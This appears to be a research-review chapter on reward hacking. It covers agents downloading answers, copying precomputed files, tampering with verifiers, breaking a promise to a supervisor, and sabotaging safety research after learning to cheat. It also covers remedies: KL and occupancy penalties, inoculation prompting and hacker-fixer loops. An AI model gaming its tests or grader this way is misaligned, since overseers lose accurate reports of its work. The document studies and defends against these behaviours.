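If a gaming channel adds to a score, closing it should remove that gain and leave honest work unaffected. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's AI team, tried this while training a coding model to fix faults in real software projects. The projects' developers had already fixed these faults, so the answers were online. Qwen removed the later project history and the links to the code-hosting site GitHub from the model's copies of the projects, but as training went on the model learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the answers.

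The team then added a blocker that stopped any command containing both a link to a code repository and the name of a download tool, and sent the agent a notice that the action was prohibited. After inspecting transcripts by hand, Qwen reported that the blocker had effectively eliminated the behaviour. The average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 in training with the blocker, as one would expect if the agents were working through the problems themselves.

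The comparison is good evidence that agents needed this channel to copy the answers. It also counts against the idea that removing the project history had been enough. It is weaker evidence that all gaming had stopped, since Qwen gives no count of the transcripts it inspected and does not describe a blind review. It also leaves open how much of the unblocked model's score was real. Testing each model with the channel both open and closed would show this, as in these invented results:

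| | Score with channel open | Score with channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with channel open | 80% | 58% |
| Trained with channel closed | 68% | 66% |

The channel accounts for 22 points of the first model's score. With the channel closed, the first model scores 8 points lower than the second, so it seems to have learned less about fixing software. If all four scores were about equal, that would refute the claim that the channel inflates the score.

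*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured gaming and correct work separately. A program outside the agent's reach checked its answers, and another searched its actions for exploits. In one task, the agent had to search a large log for certain records. An honest solution took about eight steps, but in one run the agent finished in two by copying precomputed answers from a file it found in a nearby folder.

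Thaman then removed such files, protected the checking code and verified the intermediate steps. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share with correct answers barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the models had used exploits only on tasks they could not do, the share with correct answers could have fallen by several points. Most of the gaming on these tasks was therefore probably unnecessary.

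When Thaman made tasks harder to complete honestly but left the same shortcuts in place, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. For o3, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A team that switches to harder tasks may see more gaming even if its agent hasn't changed, which is another reason to rule out a changed test before concluding that the agent has changed.

All these rates depend on the program that detects exploits. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that result is consistent with missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, nearly as high as the original exploit rate.

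### Comparing models before and after training

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. On the same tasks, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% intervals, 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, do not overlap, and the difference was similar in all four families of tasks.

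This is evidence against noise, different tasks and different initial training as explanations. It does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed between the two models, which is why Thaman calls the comparison observational. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compare four more pairs, in which developers trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled on coding tasks but rose by only 43% on other tasks, which is consistent with much of the training having involved mathematics and code.

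Greater ability is still a serious alternative to drift, and may explain part of a rise in the exploit rate after training. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the more complicated tasks to exploit them. A fairer test would compare the models only on tasks where both can carry out the exploit when asked.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives every model the same tools and instructions, and attributes any difference in their behaviour to training. This design rules out changes in the test as an explanation. But models from different developers differ in much more than their exposure to gameable rewards, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

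### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to help its user when the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

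They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that graders prefer one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not).

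A positive difference means the model agrees with the grader. For example, rates of 90% and 30% would give a difference of 60 percentage points.

The test must give models contrasting beliefs about what each party wants. In early trials, the researchers changed models' beliefs about what only one party wanted, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

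To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, but the method may also be biased towards the grader. Such a bias would matter less when comparing versions of one model.

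Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

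Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise in 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

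These results make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, because the model followed the grader even when the model had learned that others wanted the opposite. However, the results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the method assumes that the invented documents changed nothing else relevant about the model. The researchers also needed many attempts to make the method work, so a result of zero on a new model could simply mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

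Reward-seeking is also different from drift. A reward-seeking model can earn a valid score if the grader is accurate. The lookup-table compiler produced a false score whether or not the agent had any concept of a grader.

### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim | Confirming evidence | Refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The metric overstates progress | It gains more than an independent measure by a margin set in advance, on fresh tests and with the same population | A precise comparison excludes a gap of that size |
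| Optimisation caused the gap | The gap grows with optimisation pressure, and grows less without it | The gap grows just as much without pressure on the metric |
| A particular channel inflates the score | The score falls when someone closes the channel, while a reference solution still passes | Closing the channel leaves the score unchanged |
| The agent misunderstood the task | Naming the forbidden shortcut stops the gaming, with no threat of a penalty | The agent uses the shortcut after an explicit prohibition |
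| Training increased gaming | Later versions of one model game more on tasks that all versions are able to exploit | The rate stays the same on those tasks |
| The model sides with its grader over its users | Its behaviour reverses when their supposed preferences swap, and follows the grader each time | Its behaviour follows the users each time |

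## Redesigning the metric and limiting how hard it is optimised

A team that knows why its metric fails can choose a remedy that addresses the cause, but the wrong remedy may achieve nothing. For example, rerunning unreliable tests won't stop a program from passing them with a lookup table of expected answers.

| Fault | Remedy | In the coding example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted goals | Measure them, even roughly | Add tests that combine features | Each new measure can be gamed too |
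| Regressional error | Reduce the noise | Average several runs and add tests | Errors that recur every time remain |
| Extremal error | Limit the search | Try fewer candidate programs | The limit also excludes unusually good programs |
| Causal error | Reward something that produces the objective | Score working features, not length of code | Someone has to know what causes what |
| Adversarial error | Hide or randomise part of the metric | Choose the tests after delivery | Secrets leak, and random scores seem unfair |

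Manheim gives an example of causal error. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts awarding marks for questions. Pupils then ask questions that waste the class's time. Counting the questions more accurately would not help, because asking questions did not cause the original pupils to learn more.

### Design options and their costs

*Diversification* means using several metrics. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count towards it, so adding even crude measures of them, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to drop them. But designers have to work out how people could game each added metric, and the people being judged may no longer know what to focus on. More tests also take up more lesson time.

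*Secrecy* about the metric makes gaming harder because people do not know what to aim at. They still need to understand the objective, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, so it works best for a metric that is used once and then replaced. Even when an exam is new each year, students can predict the usual types of question.

*Randomisation* leaves part of the metric to chance. Suppose a user has ten tests for an agent's program but can run only one. If the agent knows which one, it can write special code for that test and always pass. If the user picks the test at random after delivery, the same trick works one time in ten. Running all ten and averaging the results would reduce the trick's expected benefit equally, so the random draw mainly saves the user from running nine tests. However, two equally good programs can get different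 scores, which people tend to find unfair.

With *later specification*, the designer fixes some of the weights, or discards some of the measures, after the work is finished. People who know this have less reason to game a measure that may not count. However, they have to wait for feedback, and whoever makes the choice can use it to favour friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric undecided and giving the choice to someone with no stake in the outcome.

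A designer can also *limit maximisation* by rewarding everyone who reaches a set standard and paying nothing extra for exceeding it. Salespeople with such a bonus have less reason to steal each other's customers. But they may stop trying once they reach the standard, and a limit can itself become a target. Manheim cites airlines, which responded to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to it as they could.

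Finally, an organisation can keep the metric but stop attaching rewards to it. A manager might use performance figures to find out who needs help but not to set bonuses. This can be hard to sustain. Britain's phonics check for six-year-olds began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties, but soon became a way to judge schools. Manheim argues from cases like these and does not test the options against one another, so they are best treated as ideas to try on a particular metric.

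### When averaging helps

In the earlier noise model, quality and measurement error each have a variance of 1, so a program scoring 3 on one metric has an expected quality of 1.5. If the user averages two such metrics with independent errors, the error variance falls to 0.5, and an average score of 3 implies an expected quality of 3 / (1 + 0.5) = 2. If both metrics make exactly the same error, the expected quality is still 1.5.

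Between these extremes, the error variance of an average of *n* metrics is

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With ρ = 0.8, two metrics give a variance of 0.9, and a million metrics give 0.8. Adding metrics soon stops helping if they share a flaw. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on all the tests.

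Averaging can also fail when only one metric has the flaw. Across the visible and held-out suites, the genuine compiler described earlier averages 48% and the lookup table 48.5%, so the average narrowly favours the table. Taking the lower of each program's two scores gives the compiler 43% and the table 0%, which is clearly the right order. This is a harsher standard, though, because bad luck on either suite is enough to give a good program a low score.

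A *reward ensemble* applies this idea to reward models. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, such as by taking the average or the minimum. The models often learn from the same preference data, so they may all overrate long answers. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained a chatbot with an ensemble as a baseline. The resulting chatbot was only slightly better than the starting model. They conclude that ensembles are not enough by themselves, but can supply a better proxy for other methods to optimise.

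### Penalising distance from the starting model

With the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the training objective, as Wang and colleagues give it, is

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

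This formula shows when the penalty is strong enough. Suppose the starting model produces some exploit in one answer out of 1,000, and the reward model scores it 5 points above every other answer. With β = 1, the best policy uses the exploit in 13% of answers. If the exploit scores 10 points above the rest, that rises to 96%. With β = 5, the two figures are 0.3% and 0.7%. But the same calculation applies to a rare, excellent answer with the same score advantage, so a stronger penalty also limits real improvement. Stopping training early involves a similar trade-off.

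### Penalising unusual situations

Small changes in behaviour can add up when an agent acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that put lowering the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so that its choices stayed close to the reference, while the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

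They therefore penalise changes in the *occupancy measure* μ, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Their objective is

maximise J(π, P) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀), with λ = σ √(1 − *r*²).

J(π, P) is the average proxy reward, σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and *r* is now the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy. A weaker correlation makes the penalty stronger. The *χ² divergence* is the sum of μ_π²/μ₀ over all situations and actions, minus 1.

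The χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in a situation and the trained policy spends 10%. The KL divergence is then 0.37 and the χ² divergence is 9.8. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, KL rises to 0.60, while χ² rises to about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five settings. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

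| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

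Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose setting, the occupancy penalty also achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions, so the small difference in the last row comes only from using χ² instead of KL.

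In the pandemic setting, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11% of the possible improvement. The proxy omits the political cost of lockdown decisions, and keeping a policy close to its starting point cannot add that cost to the objective.

The table also makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because it uses the strength that gave the best true reward in each case. A team that could not measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. Results could also vary widely between runs. A KL penalty on the situations visited had a good median in the traffic setting (−1.34), but its standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

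### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues start from the same correlation *r* but assume the worst about everything else. They consider every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do well on whichever is least favourable:

max over π, min over R, of J(π, R).

The inner problem has an exact solution. If a policy raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations, its worst-case change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

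*r g* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *g*²).

The first term is the part of the proxy's gain that carries over to the objective. The second is the most harm that all other changes in the policy's behaviour could do, given the correlation.

For example, if *r* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.5. The similar bound in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*, guarantees only 0.41. Both bounds fall to zero when χ² reaches about 2.8, so the newer formula gives a tighter bound but does not certify any additional policies.

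Both depend on the correlation *r*, which is hard to know. With χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of 0.2, but a correlation of 0.6 allows a loss of 0.2. Liu and colleagues tried several values of *r* in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward but does not reveal the real correlation.

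In the same five settings, their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, since the new method optimises the worst case. A fairer comparison used 1,000 random reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. The robust policies had a higher average reward and less variation across most of the range of correlations.

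In the earlier method, the penalty should be infinite in any situation that the reference policy never reaches, but the program has to estimate it with a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues also found that this classifier got too little training, and policies still entered such situations. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem.

A second version of the robust method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This rules out far-fetched objectives, and designers can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy neglects. The method performed worse when the true reward included features missing from the list, so it does not solve the problem of omitted goals either.

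### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to trust a reward less when there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action *a* in state *s* as

μ(*s*, *a*) / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here μ is the average of several estimators' values for the action, σ_m measures how much those values differ, and σ_h measures how much human raters disagree about the reward. The constants λ, α and β set the size of the discount.

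Suppose λ = 1 and the bracketed term it multiplies is 3 for an action worth 8 and 0.25 for an action worth 5. Their scores are 8/(1 + 3) = 2 and 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4, so the agent picks the second, safer action. But if the estimators and raters all make the same mistake, they agree, and the formula applies no discount. A shared mistake violates the method's explicit assumption that rewards are less accurate where uncertainty is higher.

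The formula also goes wrong when values are negative, as they are in the traffic and glucose settings. If the two actions are worth −8 and −5, their scores become −2 and −4, and the agent picks the first, which is both worse and less certain. Singha's proof that the score behaves sensibly covers only positive values.

In the main experiment, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave misleading rewards, and three simulated raters stood in for people. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, which is 93.6% fewer. The discounting agent's average reward was 1.23, compared with 166 for the ordinary agent. Singha attributes the lower reward to avoiding the traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so the agent may often have failed to get there. An agent that stood still would also avoid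 every trap. Another table in the paper gives 10 and 141 trap visits for a grid of the same size, which makes the counts hard to interpret.

### Inoculation prompting

A model that learns to game its training tests can also become *misaligned* more broadly, behaving harmfully in situations unrelated to those tests. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent this spread while leaving the faulty metric in place. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the exploit, then remove it before anyone uses the model. They hope the model learns to exploit tests when told to, without learning a general habit of cheating.

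Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than after training without that request. With two of the four wordings, it did better than before training. The wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

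MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting with reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Their models learned to exploit coding tests, then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The inoculated models still exploited the tests. The main alternative, ordinary safety training after the cheating, removed the misalignment in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some evaluations where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation prompting when training Claude models.

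Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by hard-coding answers or ending the program before the tests ran. With inoculation, models that learned to cheat were about as well behaved as models that never learned to. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

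Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without inoculation. So approval of a rule in a model's answers is a poor guide to how later training will affect the model.

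### Misalignment behind a trigger

Inoculation relies on the model behaving differently when the instruction is absent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in nearly 100% of cases when the prompt included a sentence hinting at a loophole, and almost never without that sentence.

The danger is that other text in a prompt may have the same effect as the missing instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), but with harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", it gave misaligned answers that the original model did not.

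In another experiment, training data led the model to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. Adding an inoculation prompt about role-play during training usually cut this to almost nothing. Using the same prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered the claim. A different inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the wording.

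These models learned by imitating fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the two differences separately. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then reused the inoculation prompt while asking about other topics. The rate of misaligned answers was 21.6% when the training examples came from another model and 11.6% when they came from GPT-4.1 itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed still cut it to 6.3%, so most of the fall had some other cause.

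Anthropic's method may therefore leave less hidden misalignment than these experiments suggest, but those experiments did not test it under full reinforcement learning. Developers who use inoculation should at least test the finished model with the inoculation prompt and similar requests. A coding agent's user might easily write "just make the tests pass", which is close to an instruction to exploit the tests.

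### Fixing the metric or limiting the damage

Wichers and colleagues argue that better oversight can be too expensive or infeasible, especially as models approach superhuman ability. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar argument about objectives such as good driving, which involves comfort, speed, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure and weigh. On this view, developers will always train on flawed metrics and need ways to make the flaws less harmful.

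The reason to fix the metric is that a model rewarded for an exploit is under less pressure to learn the task. Inoculation may preserve the model's character, but training still rewards the exploit. A corrected metric can prevent both the exploit and the damage to character. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained in an environment without the loopholes neither became misaligned nor learned to cheat.

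Fixing a metric requires someone to find the fault, and limiting the damage avoids only part of that work. An inoculation prompt usually has to describe the unwanted behaviour, so developers need some idea of what the model will exploit. A penalty can restrain exploits that nobody has thought of, but choosing its strength takes some knowledge of how well the proxy tracks the objective. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a possible middle course, which is to label each piece of feedback with how it was produced, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour people want. The evidence for it so far is two small experiments.

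The better choice depends on the fault and on how people use the score. Cutting off the coding agent's access to GCC is easy and closes a known loophole, so there is little reason to leave it open and manage the consequences. No comparable fix exists for a reward model that slightly overrates confident answers, so a penalty on distance from the starting model may be the best protection available. Inoculation does not help when the score decides which program to release, because a faulty test suite will still pass the lookup table.

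## Repairing a broken metric and checking the repair

Once a team has ruled out other explanations for a suspicious score and found the exploit, it can repair the metric. The repair counts as verified only if the known exploit now fails and the reference solution still passes.

A bad repair can pass both tests. A verifier that accepted only exact copies of the reference solution would pass them but reject every other correct program. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong solutions that coding benchmarks have accepted. To avoid rejecting correct ones, it counts a new test as evidence against a solution only if the solution fails it, the reference passes it, and the test checks something the task requires. A repaired verifier should likewise accept correct solutions that look nothing like the reference.

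The third test of a repair is whether it resists new attacks. The result depends on who attacks and how many times they try. If one attack in five could beat the verifier, three independent attacks would still all fail 51% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the size of a held-out suite. It takes 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%.

### An invented repair

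Suppose a user wants a program that calculates delivery charges. The verifier runs it on 20 fixed orders and checks the charges. An agent submits a program that recognises those orders and returns stored answers.

The user's first repair generates new orders for every run, gets the right charges from the reference solution, and checks that the tested program prints exactly the same text as the reference. This rejects the stored answers and accepts the reference. But it also rejects a second correct program, which prints "5.00" where the reference prints "5", although the specification allows both. The second repair compares the amounts as numbers, so it accepts both formats.

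The user then invites new attacks, and one succeeds. The first repair put the reference solution on the same machine as the submitted programs, so a program can copy the reference solution's answers. The original verifier did not allow this. The third repair runs submitted programs on a separate machine.

| Program | Correct result | Original verifier | First repair | Second repair | Third repair |
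|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Second correct program | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stored answers | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Copies the reference's answers | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The user should rerun all four programs after every change, because a later repair can undo an earlier one. If 30 further attacks all fail, the user can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 10% of the time, though a more skilled attacker might do better.

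### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this process. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through the command line. Three leading models, which could not see the verifier's code, tried to pass each task without doing the work. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). An AI judge separated the exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand.

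The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). This figure apparently comes from the same audit, since both papers report 3,632 successful exploits. The papers agree on the SETA benchmark, but one reports 85 hackable tasks in the Terminal-Bench family and the other 171.

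The loop uses three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. It leaves out any task that the solver cannot do in four attempts, and then works as follows:

1. **Attack.** The hacker has up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to reject it.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop removes the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.
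4. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the new verifier, for up to ten rounds.

Zhong and colleagues also let the hacker read the verifier's code, so that a weak model could find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. They let fixers share patches between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the patched verifiers. In some attacks the researchers described a published exploit to the attacker, and in others it had to find its own.

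| Benchmark | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Published exploits succeed | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeed | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks succeed | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Published exploits succeed | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeed | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts pass | 76% | 65% |

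### Why the two benchmarks differ

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and all the tasks used here share one verifier. A patch that works on one task therefore works on the others. The researchers measured the results on a single task. That task's final verifier contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself. Terminal Bench's tasks are much more varied and share only some of their test code, so fewer patches carry over.

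The exploits also differed. The eight published exploits for Terminal Bench all interfere with software that the verifier relies on, which is possible because the agent and the verifier share an environment. Stricter tests help little if the agent controls the program that runs them. Zeng and colleagues' later experiments support this explanation. Moving the verifier to a separate environment, before any other repair, cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at such attacks from 95% to 18%. Running the whole loop without this separation left the rate at 82%.

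Changing the verifier cannot repair every task. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the same evidence in that test environment, so no test could detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

The 0% on KernelBench is also limited evidence, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the verifier. It shows that the repaired verifier rejects those programs, but not that it would withstand an attacker who had studied it. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 53 KernelBench tasks that they had repaired with their own version of the loop. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could read the repaired verifier's code, and in none when it couldn't.

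### How a repair blocks correct work

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by using the reference solution in place of the solver. One patch disabled the standard way of submitting custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution doesn't use that method, so it still passed. The loop's final verifier rejected every attack in the test set, but also every honest solution.

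The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it relax two of the defences. Afterwards, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions passed, the same as before the repairs, and the attacks still failed. The fixer had corrected the fault without this help in round 11, when it tested its patch on a typical solution and narrowed the patch, but in round 12 it imported the broad version again from the shared patches.

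Terminal Bench did have an AI solver, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell by 11 percentage points. One honest pass shows only that at least one correct approach still works. In one task, for example, the agent had to correct a faulty statistical program, and the fixer added a check that compared part of the calculation with the reference solution's. The check stopped agents from faking a successful result, but it also rejected solutions that used a slightly different formula.

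### Stricter checks on each patch

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weak model could protect verifiers against much stronger ones. Their method moves grading to a separate environment, which receives only the files that the task asks the agent to produce. Each patch must then pass three checks:

- **Review:** a model looks for patches that weaken the tests or change the task.
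- **Replay:** every honest solution collected so far must still pass.
- **Fresh attempt:** a solver that has not seen the verifier or the reference solution must complete the task.

In one task, a patch accepted all 11 earlier solutions but rejected the fresh attempt, because the patch had stopped copying a file that the attempt needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the defence.

GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that it could both solve and exploit. Claude Opus 5, one of three stronger models, then produced these results:

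| Verifier | Honest attempts pass | Own attacks succeed | Attacks based on published exploits succeed | Attacks with the verifier's code succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate grading and 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

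The verifier in the last row has the lowest attack rates, so a team that measured only attacks would choose it. But it is the worst verifier in the table because it rejects so much honest work.

The first few rounds achieved the most. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. The recorded cost of model use was about $1.45 per task.

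The method labels a verifier "robust" after three failed attacks, but the researchers warn that this does not guarantee security. One KernelBench verifier received the label, and Opus 5 later beat it by distorting the speed measurement.

### Rajan's audit

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked supposed exploits and repairs by running them. The main audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software faults and the developers' own fix is the reference solution. A model proposed wrong fixes that might pass the tests. Rajan then compared each passing fix with the reference, first by its text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable only if at least one passing fix behaved differently from the reference.

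Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing fixes for 14 tasks, but on three of them every supposed exploit was the correct fix. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average rate over three runs was 57.8%. A hackability rate therefore means little without the attacker's name.

Both attackers had seen the beginning of the correct fix and been told not to use it. When Rajan withheld this excerpt from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the supposed exploits were the correct fix, compared with 4% when the model could see it. The attacker labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". If a fault needs only a small correction, making that correction may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

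A fix can behave differently from the reference and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the fault report describes lowers the two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

Rajan also tested whether public results could identify hackable tasks. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, agents passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because an attacker can hack only tasks whose tests it can pass. Among tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the evidence for any remaining gap was modest (*p* = 0.014 with three runs combined). An unusually high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a task needs repair.

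### Most of the repairs failed

Rajan next had a model write tests to block exploits on eleven tasks, three of which turned out not to be hackable. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The faults in the tests included a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Adding such tests to a benchmark would cause correct work to fail.

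An AI judge then assessed whether the tests would block the exploits. In a run that did not first discard tests that rejected the reference, the judge reported that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

Across four versions of the procedure, Rajan could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts by running the code. The judge was right in 31 cases and wrong in 30. In 14 of the wrong cases the test rejected the reference, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference and the exploit. Such verdicts would be a poor basis for rewarding a repair.

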